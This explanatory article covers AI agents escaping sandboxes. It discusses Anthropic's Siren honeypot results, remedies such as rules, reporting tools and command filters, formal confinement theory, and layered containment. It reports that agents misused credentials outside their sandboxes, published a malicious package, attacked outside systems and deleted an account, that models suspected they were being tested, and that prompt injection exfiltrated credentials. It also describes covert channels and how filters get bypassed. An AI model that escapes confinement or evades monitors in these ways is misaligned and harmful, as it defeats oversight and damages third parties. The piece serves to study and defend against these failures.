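The four most recent models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. If each model went through each of the 1,700 scenarios once, those rates correspond to about 10 to 27 cases for each recent model and about 440 for Mythos 5.

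In a typical case of misaligned use, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, convinced that its task allowed this. O'Rahilly and Kaviani take this as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of security.

Some news reports confused how often models reached outside with how often they misused the bait. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) says recent models tried to get out in 0.6 to 1.6% of cases. IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* correctly warns that this is the rate of misaligned use. The mistake makes recent models look much more restrained than they were, since they reached outside at least 13 times as often as they misused the bait.

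The 1,700 scenarios are not 1,700 independent tests, because they share 26 sandboxes. If *n* scenarios come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With *m* = 65 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, that is about 230. The standard error would then be about 3 percentage points for Mythos 5's rate of 25.8%, and about 0.8 points for a rate of 1.6%. The gap between Mythos 5 and the recent models is far too large to be chance, but the differences among the recent models may mean nothing.

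Anthropic can't fully explain the improvement. It added examples of respecting boundaries to its training data and to some of its reinforcement learning tasks, but says these are not enough to explain Mythos 5.2's result. That model's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning.

### The wording that drew them out

The researchers compared the original scenarios with three edited versions to find out which parts of the tempting text mattered. One left out deadlines and stated costs, another left out wording about searching and permission, and the third had no tempting text. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that the wording about searching and permission, such as an instruction to search more widely and thoroughly, may have led the models to reach outside the sandbox.

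An agent told to search thoroughly is being asked to explore, with no stated limit on where to stop. A deadline gives the agent a reason to hurry but no reason to think the answer is somewhere new. None of the texts authorised the agent to leave the sandbox, but it could interpret broad wording about where to look as covering the host's files too.

This makes the scenarios less artificial than they might seem. Someone who tells an agent to "look everywhere" for a missing file is probably not thinking about sandboxes.

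### Stating the rules

The simplest remedy was to narrow the instructions. The researchers added a description of the sandbox and six rules, including bans on reading the host's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to unapproved destinations. If the task required access the agent lacked, it was to stop and tell someone.

With these additions, agents reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often, depending on the model. Anthropic puts the resulting rate for recent models at about 2% or less, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Telling the agents where the boundary was therefore prevented most of this behaviour.

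With the rules, Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios. Since the rules cut every model's rate by at least 68%, it must have reached outside in more than 70% of scenarios without them. It also responded to a reminder of the rules in the replayed PyPI run, but not reliably.

### A way to report the flaw

The researchers also gave agents a tool for reporting a flaw to the people who run the sandbox. The tool lowered the rate at which agents reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. The 33-point drop must have come from one of the two older models, because no recent model's rate started above 32%.

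A second tool let an agent check whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, the recent models reached outside in 1.1 to 10% of scenarios. O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that the agent worth building is one that finds such a flaw, stays inside and tells someone.

### A filter on commands, and all three together

The third remedy was the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In this mode, a separate model checks each action against the user's request before the action runs. When the researchers replayed the episodes of misuse, this model blocked the first command directed at the bait in 96 to 100% of them.

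That figure is probably too favourable, because the researchers had adjusted the filter using the same episodes. They also tested it only on shell commands, while some of Claude Code's other tools, including those that read files, bypass the check. In the September assessment of its real incidents, Anthropic had found that its automatic-mode filters would have blocked two of the three main ones.

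With all three remedies in place, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. The behaviour could still occur in the models that scored zero. If *n* independent trials produce no cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. That limit is 0.18% if the 1,700 scenarios are independent, but 1.3% if they are equivalent to only 230 independent ones.

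The combined result also doesn't show how much each remedy contributed. The filter probably mattered a lot for Mythos 5, since the model still reached outside so often with the rules alone.

The remedies made some agents less useful. For two models, the completion rate on tasks that were possible without leaving fell by about nine percentage points. An agent that stops when it is unsure about a boundary will sometimes stop when it has permission to continue.

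### Did the models know it was a test?

In 43 to 67% of scenarios, the recent models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, with Sonnet 5.5 doing so most often. The two older models did so in 29% and 36%. The models that behaved better also suspected a test more often, and Anthropic doesn't know whether the suspicion made them careful or training produced both.

The published rates do put a limit on how much the stated suspicion can explain. Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which a model mentions a test, and *M* its overall rate of misaligned use. Even if all the misuse happened in the other scenarios, the rate there would be at most

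*M* / (1 − *s*).

Using the highest values for any recent model, *M* = 1.6% and *s* = 67%, gives 4.8%. That is well below the overall 12.7% of Mythos 5.1, so the improvement does not seem to come only from scenarios in which the model said it suspected something.

The calculation doesn't cover suspicions that a model kept to itself. It is also much less informative about how often models reach outside. If a model reached outside in 21% of scenarios, all of them among the 33% in which it mentioned no test, its rate within that 33% would be 64%. A model could therefore have a strong tendency to reach outside but hold back when it suspects a test.

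It could also have the opposite effect. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* reports O'Rahilly's remark that, in other experiments, Claude seemed to respect limits better when it believed the situation was real. If so, Siren overstates how often the models would misbehave outside a test. But this is reassuring only if a model can recognise a real situation, and Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation while attacking real systems.

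### Simulated versions of the real incidents

For its September assessment, Anthropic built tests that recreated parts of its own incidents and those at other companies. One was a faulty capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Others could be completed only by probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary, and one was based on parts of the Hugging Face attack.

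In the CTF, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to real systems, and says that uncertainty about the test itself makes it hard to know how worrying the 30% rate is.

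Before the incidents disclosed in July, the company's tests had never included a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. A low escape rate on those tests would therefore have been little help in predicting the incidents.

Mythos 5's rates vary greatly between tests:

| Test | What the testers counted | Rate for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
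| Siren with all three remedies | Misaligned use of the bait | 0.1% of scenarios |
| AISI's July tests on the open internet | Runs with unsanctioned actions | About 21% of runs |
| Siren without remedies | Misaligned use of the bait | 25.8% of scenarios |
| Anthropic's faulty CTF | Severely harmful action | Roughly 80% of runs |

Some of this variation comes from what each test counted, but the tasks also differed. The Siren task was routine maintenance, while the CTF task was to attack something, with no legitimate way to succeed. The order of the models is more consistent. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos 5.1 in both of Anthropic's tests, by a factor of two in Siren and nearly three in the CTF.

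### Comparing one model with another

A test can make one model look more willing to break the rules than another when it is only more skilled. This happens if the test counts completed attacks. A model that tries and fails does not appear in such a count, which therefore combines propensity with ability:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success once attempted).

Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but one succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the other in 20%. They complete attacks in 27% and 6% of runs, so the first looks more than four times as willing, although both try equally often. The rate of completed attacks is relevant to someone who might be attacked, while the rate of attempts would be more useful to someone trying to train a safer model.

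Siren largely avoids this problem because its openings are easy to find, but it is not an independent test. Anthropic chose the sandboxes, used its own model to write the tempting texts, and tested only Claude models. Siren therefore can't show whether Claude is more or less likely to leave than other companies' models. Anthropic did publish a rate of 25.8% for one of its models, but it also published much better rates for later ones.

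Siren may also become less informative with use. Since Haiku 5.5, Anthropic has published Siren results in the technical documents for new models and used them in release decisions, which gives the company a reason to train for a low score. If the training tasks start to resemble the test, a model could learn to avoid Siren's kind of bait without becoming more careful elsewhere.

### Why these are not rates for ordinary use

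Anthropic states that Siren's rates do not estimate how often its models misbehave in real use. Each scenario has an easy flaw with something useful behind it, and its text encourages the agent to look. Most ordinary sessions probably have none of these features.

An ordinary rate would be a weighted average,

*R* = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*,

where *rᵢ* is the rate in situation *i* and *wᵢ* is how often that situation occurs. Siren estimates *r* for a set of deliberately chosen situations and says nothing about *w*. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves an open flaw with something useful behind it, and the model misuses what it finds in 1% of those sessions. That is one case in a million sessions. A service with ten million sessions a day would still have ten cases a day.

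The test could also understate the danger in some settings. A routine maintenance task gives an agent far fewer chances to try something else than a long security exercise, which can offer thousands. Operators also run many agents at once. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of misusing the same opening, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Copies of one model in the same situation are not independent, so the real chance could be lower.

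Closing a way out is therefore safer than relying on a low rate of misuse. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation for agents it hosts says a model's behaviour is not a security control. The documentation advises customers to limit network access to the destinations an agent needs, and warns that permission to connect covers everything the agent might do there, not just the operation the customer had in mind.

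## Can a sandbox be made to hold?

Operators who close one way out of a sandbox still need to know whether there are others. Computer scientists have worked on this question since the early 1970s, and some of their answers are mathematical proofs.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and doesn't want the program's owner to learn that data. Ordinary access controls can stop the program from reading anything else, but the program could still leak what the customer gave it. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

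He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are things the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, where the amount charged could encode a few bits of data. Covert channels are effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the machine.

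Because of covert channels, almost any shared resource can carry information. Lecture notes from UNC, the University of North Carolina, describe a program that computes for a fixed interval to send a 1 and sleeps for the same interval to send a 0, while an accomplice on the same machine watches how busy it is. Other programs blur the signal, but repetition gets the message through. If the accomplice misreads each signal with probability *p*, information theory gives the channel a capacity of

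*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per signal. Even with 40% of the signals misread, *C* is about 0.029. At ten signals per second, a 128-bit key could leak in a little over seven minutes. The capacity falls to zero only at *p* = 50%, when the accomplice can do no better than guess.

Lampson considered total isolation impractical, because a confined program could then never call any other program, and even reading a file or sharing the processor involves the operating system. He proposed that every program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined itself. OpenAI's package service was not confined, so by this rule OpenAI was trusting it to withstand anything its agents sent it.

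To block covert channels, the operating system would have to disguise the program's effects, for instance by slowing the program or adding pointless disk activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seems to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

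The agents that escaped in 2026 used shared files and ordinary network connections and did not need covert channels. Such routes are much easier to block than covert channels once someone has noticed them, but Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human, will stay contained. They start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

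No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would harm people. If one could, it could also be used to find out whether any program *T* halts. One would write a new program that runs *T* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if *T* halts, so checking it would reveal whether *T* halts, which no procedure can do for every *T*.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping the agent when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. A policy of never running any program would prevent all harm but would not meet this definition. Their proof rules out only a checker that judges every program correctly. It leaves open the possibility of a checker that never approves a harmful program but sometimes rejects a harmless one.

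The proof also assumes that the agent's programming language includes an operation that harms people. A sandbox is meant to remove such operations, so it doesn't have to predict whether the agent would use them. The container around the two-legged robot's controller can refuse every network request without analysing the controller. The theorem is therefore a more serious obstacle for monitors that predict an agent's behaviour than for barriers that restrict it. But a useful agent usually needs some operations that can cause harm, such as sending messages, so somebody has to judge which messages are acceptable.

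### Proofs about a restricted design

An engineer only has to verify the program that will run, not every possible program. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can verify arbitrary AI systems, but argue that developers can build systems from parts with proven properties.

The main example is a filter on a model's output. A "judge" program decides whether each output is acceptable for the given input, and the filter replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. For the robot, the judge might reject any joint force above 100 newtons. No controller could then exceed that limit, however it was trained. Testing every input in advance is feasible only for tiny systems. An input of just 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, which would take about 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second.

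The filter works only if the model always finishes computing, because the judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, since it takes a fixed number of operations. But an agent calls its model in a loop, which may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also warn that a judge designed for single outputs gives no guarantee about the loop as a whole. An agent might do harm through a series of commands that each look acceptable.

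Writing the judge is the harder problem, because the program must recognise every command that could harm a stranger's computer, whereas a limit on force is easy to state. Alfonseca and colleagues had already dismissed restricted designs for a similar reason. They argue that an AI built to help with epidemics or poverty would need to be too general, and take in too much of the world, for existing methods of proof to handle.

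Fox (2024) disputes the impossibility claim itself in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox argues that the theorem can't in general be used to decide whether a machine has a trait such as being contained. Proving containment is therefore not necessarily impossible, but this argument doesn't prove that any actual sandbox will hold.

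Even a valid proof may stop applying when the system changes. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system, but argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after the system next modifies itself. Developers could allow only certain changes, which limits how far the system can improve, or stop the system and check it again after each change, which delays it.

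Gumbau Mezquita also considers checkers that test a limited set of cases and approve any system that behaves correctly on them. For every such checker, there is a sequence of changing systems that always passes and always misbehaves on some case outside the set. Gumbau Mezquita constructs this sequence deliberately and does not claim it is likely to arise by accident. But selection can produce something similar without anyone intending it, as when Ofria's organisms passed their test and then copied themselves faster outside it.

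### What isolation costs

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed an "oracle", an AI confined and used only to answer questions. Alfonseca and colleagues, drawing on Bostrom's later work, write that completely isolating such a system would waste most of what a superintelligence could offer, but that even a narrow channel of communication might not be safe.

Letting the oracle send out more can make it more useful, but also leaves more room for harm. If it may answer only yes or no, each answer carries one bit, which is too little to do much harm or give much help. If it may write a 10,000-line program, it could solve a real problem, but someone has to run that program outside the sandbox, probably without understanding every line.

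Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) compares three commercial products that involve similar choices. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and can't reach the user's own files, so it can do little damage but has limited uses. The programming agent Claude Code works on the user's computer, with access to its files and command line. Claude Cowork, meant for people who don't program, runs code in a virtual machine that can see the folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder, but nothing else on the computer.

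Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Companies that tried Anthropic's Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A stronger barrier could therefore mean that people take longer to notice an agent trying to get past it.

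The trade-off is even sharper for open-ended search, which is supposed to keep producing new things instead of reaching a fixed goal. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control. The designer of such a search specifies conditions that might lead to a product, but not the product itself. Evolution, for instance, rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. The paper compares two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study and share whatever they like, and may discover dangerous weapons. In the other, a central agency controls their work, and they may discover very little.

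One question is whether a search can find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. A simple proposed benchmark is to have novelty search discover as many behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates would crash, and a filter rejects 99% of those but also 20% of the harmless ones. On average, one crashing candidate still gets through, and the search loses 1,980 harmless ones. The losses may include the most original ideas, because a filter is likely to be least reliable on unfamiliar behaviour. In a sandbox, the search could try all 10,000 safely, if the sandbox holds.

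Ecoffet and colleagues write that they have few confident recommendations, and later papers raise further concerns. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, which is more dangerous when a system can act immediately on its surroundings. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) warns that constraints that suit an early stage of the search may later fail.

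### Removing the reason to leave

A different approach is to design an agent that would gain nothing by leaving. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator opens the door, the episode ends, and any remaining steps earn nothing.

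At step *j* of an episode with *m* steps, numbered from 0, BoMAI maximises only the reward it expects from the rest of that episode:

*V* = E[*rⱼ* + *rⱼ*₊₁ + … + *r*ₘ₋₁].

The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then all its rewards for the episode are settled, so power there is useless to it.

For example, suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. The agent could instead spend three steps persuading the operator to leave and carry out a plan that would give it the full reward of 1 per step for the next 1,000 episodes. An agent that maximized all its future rewards would value this plan at around 10,000. BoMAI would value it at no more than 3, the most it could earn before the door opened, so it would do the honest work.

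BoMAI also explores differently from an agent with a novelty bonus. In some episodes a human mentor chooses all the actions, and the agent learns from the results. The probability that the mentor takes over is

*p* = min{1, *η* · *IG*},

where *IG* is the information the agent expects to gain about the world and about how the mentor acts, and *η* is a constant. Because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the expected sum of *p*² over all episodes is finite, so the mentor takes over less and less often. If *p* were 1/*i* in episode *i*, for instance, the mentor would take over seven or eight times in the first 1,000 episodes but only two or three times in the next 9,000. The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

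### Where the boxed agent's assumptions fail

The argument holds only if no information can leave the room during an episode and nobody has tampered with the computer. The descriptions of the world that the agent considers must also include the true one. To guarantee this, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, which is far beyond any real computer. Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as a precise object to reason about, and hope its safety features can be carried over to practical systems.

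The agent also has to learn that going outside is useless, and its past experience may not show this. Its reward could be the number the operator types or whatever number the computer has in memory, and if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the evidence perfectly. But under the second, the reward can be changed after it is entered (Cohen and colleagues call the rewards "set in silicon"), so the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting a process that later alters the memory.

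Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make the agent initially favour descriptions of the world that need little memory during an episode. A description that needs *ℓ* memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to *β*ˡ, with *β* between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, needing ten extra cells cuts the starting weight to about a thousandth. They assume that tracking the outside world as well as the room takes more memory, so the penalty should eventually eliminate the dangerous hypotheses. The evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

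Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only in the long run. With a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will very probably stop having goals outside the room after some number of episodes, but nobody knows how many, and it might try to get out before then. The proof also doesn't cover what people do with its answers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to be convincing rather than correct, but they don't consider this dangerous, since operators can learn from mistakes and try again. That is reasonable when the mistake is in a proof, but less so when it is in a drug or program that someone has already used.

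The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in almost the opposite situation. They could act on the outside world during their task, and they looked there for information that would help them pass it. Rewarding them only for the current episode would not have removed that incentive. However, operators can change an agent's incentives in simpler ways, such as letting it give up an impossible task without penalty, which stopped Anthropic's research model in every replay.

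### A million runs and two layers

Few real sandboxes come with a proof that they hold, so operators have to think about failure rates. If one run in 100,000 ends in an escape, a million runs produce ten escapes on average, and the chance of no escapes is about 1 in 22,000. Anthropic's first review in July covered 141,006 runs of security tests alone, so a million runs is not many for a large developer.

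Operators would need about 300,000 independent runs without an escape before they could be 95% confident that a sandbox's escape rate was below one in 100,000 runs. The result would apply only to similar agents doing similar tasks.

Adding a second layer can help enormously if the layers fail independently. Suppose an agent must get through both a container and a virtual machine, and each fails in one run in 1,000. Both then fail in one run in a million. But suppose a tenth of the container's failures also disable the virtual machine, perhaps because one stolen password opens both. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *c* is the share of the first layer's failures that disable the second, the chance of an escape is

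*p*₁ × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*₂] = 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001.

The chance of escape is one in 10,000, so a million runs would produce about 100 escapes instead of one. Strengthening the virtual machine would barely help, because even if *p*₂ were zero, the shared failures would still let an agent out in one run in 10,000. Giving the two layers separate passwords would help far more.

Anthropic's Cowork shows how layers of containment can depend on each other. Its virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, but only two are enforced from outside the machine's operating system and would still work if an agent took full control of that system. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent gets out only if all six fail, and that each fails one time in ten. If the failures were independent, the agent would get out one time in a million. But an agent with full control of the machine would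 need only the two outer mechanisms to fail, which would happen one time in a hundred. Anthropic knew about this dependence and deliberately kept the four inner mechanisms simple.

A layer of defense is also more likely to fail under repeated attempts. In a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first try. After 100 attempts in which the attacker could adapt, the figure was 5 to 6%. The success rate of a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an opponent that can keep trying, and an agent looking for a way out of its sandbox can often make thousands of attempts.

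### What a reset can undo

A reset can make up for some failures, but exploration in a sandbox is reversible only if everything the agent can change lies inside what the reset restores. If *W* is the set of things the agent can change and *S* is the set of things the reset restores, the condition is

*W* ⊆ *S*.

The saved copy must also date from before the change.

The account that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted from a real company's website was outside *S*. The company could restore it only if it had a backup from before the deletion. A backup works like a reset, but the victim controls it, and an agent's operator can't assume that every outside party has one.

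Withdrawing published software does not undo its effects. Removing Claude Mythos 5's malicious package from PyPI did not repair the 15 systems that had already run it, and restoring each one was up to its owner. Restoring a system also doesn't retrieve any data the program has sent out or reverse any changes it has made to other computers.

Leaked data are the hardest case, because nobody can make a reader forget them. A company can make a stolen password worthless by replacing it, as Hugging Face did, but it can't do the same for a private conversation. Lampson also pointed out that a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence, while one that leaks data generally leaves no sign. The victim may therefore not know that there is anything to repair.

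Changes can also persist inside the operator's own systems. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory from one use to the next, but many modern agents have notes and working folders that carry over. Anthropic warns that an agent would reload any malicious instructions in these files every time it starts. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used a stolen key that earlier agents had left in shared storage. Training can also make changes persist, because an agent rewarded for probing the infrastructure becomes more likely to do so again, even if every file is restored to its original state.

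Some newer sandboxes try to bring more of the agent's actions inside *S*. Rashidi describes one that groups actions and either completes or undoes each group as a whole. Its developers report that the undoing worked every time in their own evaluation. YoloFS holds back changes to files so that users can see their effects and correct them. Operators could treat messages and software releases the same way by queuing them until a person approves them, though an email can't be undone once it is sent.

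The weak point of such a queue is the person who approves the actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them.

### What developers changed in 2026

In its May account, Anthropic recommends limiting what an agent can reach before trying to influence its behaviour. Credentials that never enter a sandbox, for example, can't leak from it, whatever the agent or an attacker tries. To reduce careless approvals, Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that lets it work freely in the user's project folder but blocks network access by default. This cut approval requests by 84%. Claude Code's automatic mode stops about 83% of the actions in which Claude goes further than it should, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

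These figures don't measure how often the sandbox itself fails. The 84% measures convenience, though users may read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. At 83%, about one overreaching action in six gets through, so Anthropic says the automatic mode belongs inside a sandbox and cannot replace one.

In a test in February, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. It had no obvious reason to refuse, because the instruction came from its own user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on its access to files and the network could have stopped it.

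In another case, outside researchers showed that a planted file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic to work. In Lampson's terms, this was a leak through a legitimate channel. Anthropic now checks both where each request is going and whether it belongs to the user's own session.

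Anthropic says the standard components of its sandboxes held in every product, and the failures were in parts it had built itself. This is a good reason to use well-tested software, but not to assume it is secure. OpenAI's agents took full control of their virtual machines in July and used a flaw in the Linux kernel to reach a host. Rashidi reports that at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targeted programming agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

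Few independent studies compare ways of containing agents. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' environments and found that researchers almost never test isolation and its main alternative, detailed permissions, on the same benchmark. Some common defences do badly in tests. One study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands found that between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

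Anthropic's May account also covers only its products. The test environments that Irregular supplied were separate, and agents had already reached the internet from one of them in January. After the July incidents, Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards and began writing a guide to running them securely. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky outside tests, agrees on their scope and decides whether to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover credential handling, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and incident reporting.

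These plans address real causes of the incidents, but OpenAI's post gives no measurements of whether they work. Siren's remedies nearly eliminated misuse, but its sandboxes were deliberately open, so that result does not show whether developers have become better at closing sandboxes.

### Does the agent's restraint have to be a layer?

Most of the 2026 incidents happened without a strong barrier failing. All five cases in Irregular's environments began with an internet connection that should not have been there, and OpenAI stresses that its case among them involved no sophisticated escape or previously unknown flaw. Checking the connections before each test could have prevented all five, regardless of why the agents acted as they did. On this view, developers should fix their sandboxes before they worry about their agents' motives.

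The argument is weaker where the agent needs some outside access. The UK's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose, and OpenAI's agents needed a source of software packages. A barrier can block a connection or a command, but it often can't detect when the agent uses a permitted one for an unacceptable purpose. Rashidi cites a study in which agents given realistic prompts took harmless but unrequested actions up to 17.1% of the time, and notes that none of the papers on permissions in the survey addressed this. Anthropic likewise says that the model's own behaviour has to compensate where limits on its environment are unavailable.

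How much an agent's restraint reduces harm depends on how reliable it is. If a sandbox is open by mistake in one run in 1,000, and the agent misuses the opening in 21% of those runs, as Mythos 5 did in the institute's tests, harm occurs in about one run in 4,800. That is only about five times less often than if the agent always misused the opening. An agent that misused it 1% of the time would reduce the rate to one in 100,000. A careful model is therefore worth having, but with either agent, making the opening ten times rarer would still cut the rate of harm tenfold.

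The two layers can also fail together. The mistake that left Irregular's tests connected to the internet also made their prompts false, and in two of those cases the agent had also lost its target. Restraint measured in a sandbox that works as described may therefore not predict how an agent will behave when the sandbox is broken. Developers who rely on restraint as a layer need to test it with the connection open, the instructions wrong and the task impossible.
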